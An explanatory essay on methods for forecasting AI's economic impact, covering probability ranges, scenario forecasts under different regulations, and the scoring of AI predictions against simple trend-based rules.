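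Ranges matter most when the possible precedents point to very different results. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will add 0.5 percentage points to yearly growth, a 30% chance that it will add 2 points and a 10% chance that it will add 20. The average is 2.9 points, which matches none of the three outcomes, and more than two thirds of it comes from the least likely one. A government that planned for 2.9 points would be preparing for the wrong result in every case. The three probabilities are much more useful, and other people can dispute each one separately.

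Dessler's example shows how to treat rules the same way. The Energy Information Administration assumed in its 2023 and 2025 forecasts that President Biden's climate law would stay in force, and in its 2026 forecasts that the government would reverse it. The sharp difference between the forecasts gives a rough measure of how much depends on politics. AI forecasters could publish one growth path under current rules and another under rules that require people to approve decisions in medicine, law and finance.

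Many AI forecasts can now be scored because they look only a year or two ahead. In 2020, the experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted already considered scoring one of the most important topics in AI forecasting. Some forecasters grade themselves. The State of AI Report counts 33 of its 69 predictions since 2018 as fully correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Whether a 48% success rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were, and people who grade their own work may be lenient.

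A fairer test compares each forecast with a simple rule. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than rules that either assumed no change or extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical member's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. A forecaster who departs from the trend should still explain why, as utilities should have done when they predicted that reactor costs would stop rising.

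Accuracy on short-term forecasts may not help much in choosing between long-term ones. In the tournament, people who had forecast the near future more accurately did not differ consistently from the others in their views on the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100. Only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers when accuracy was measured, and the next large group will be resolved in 2030.
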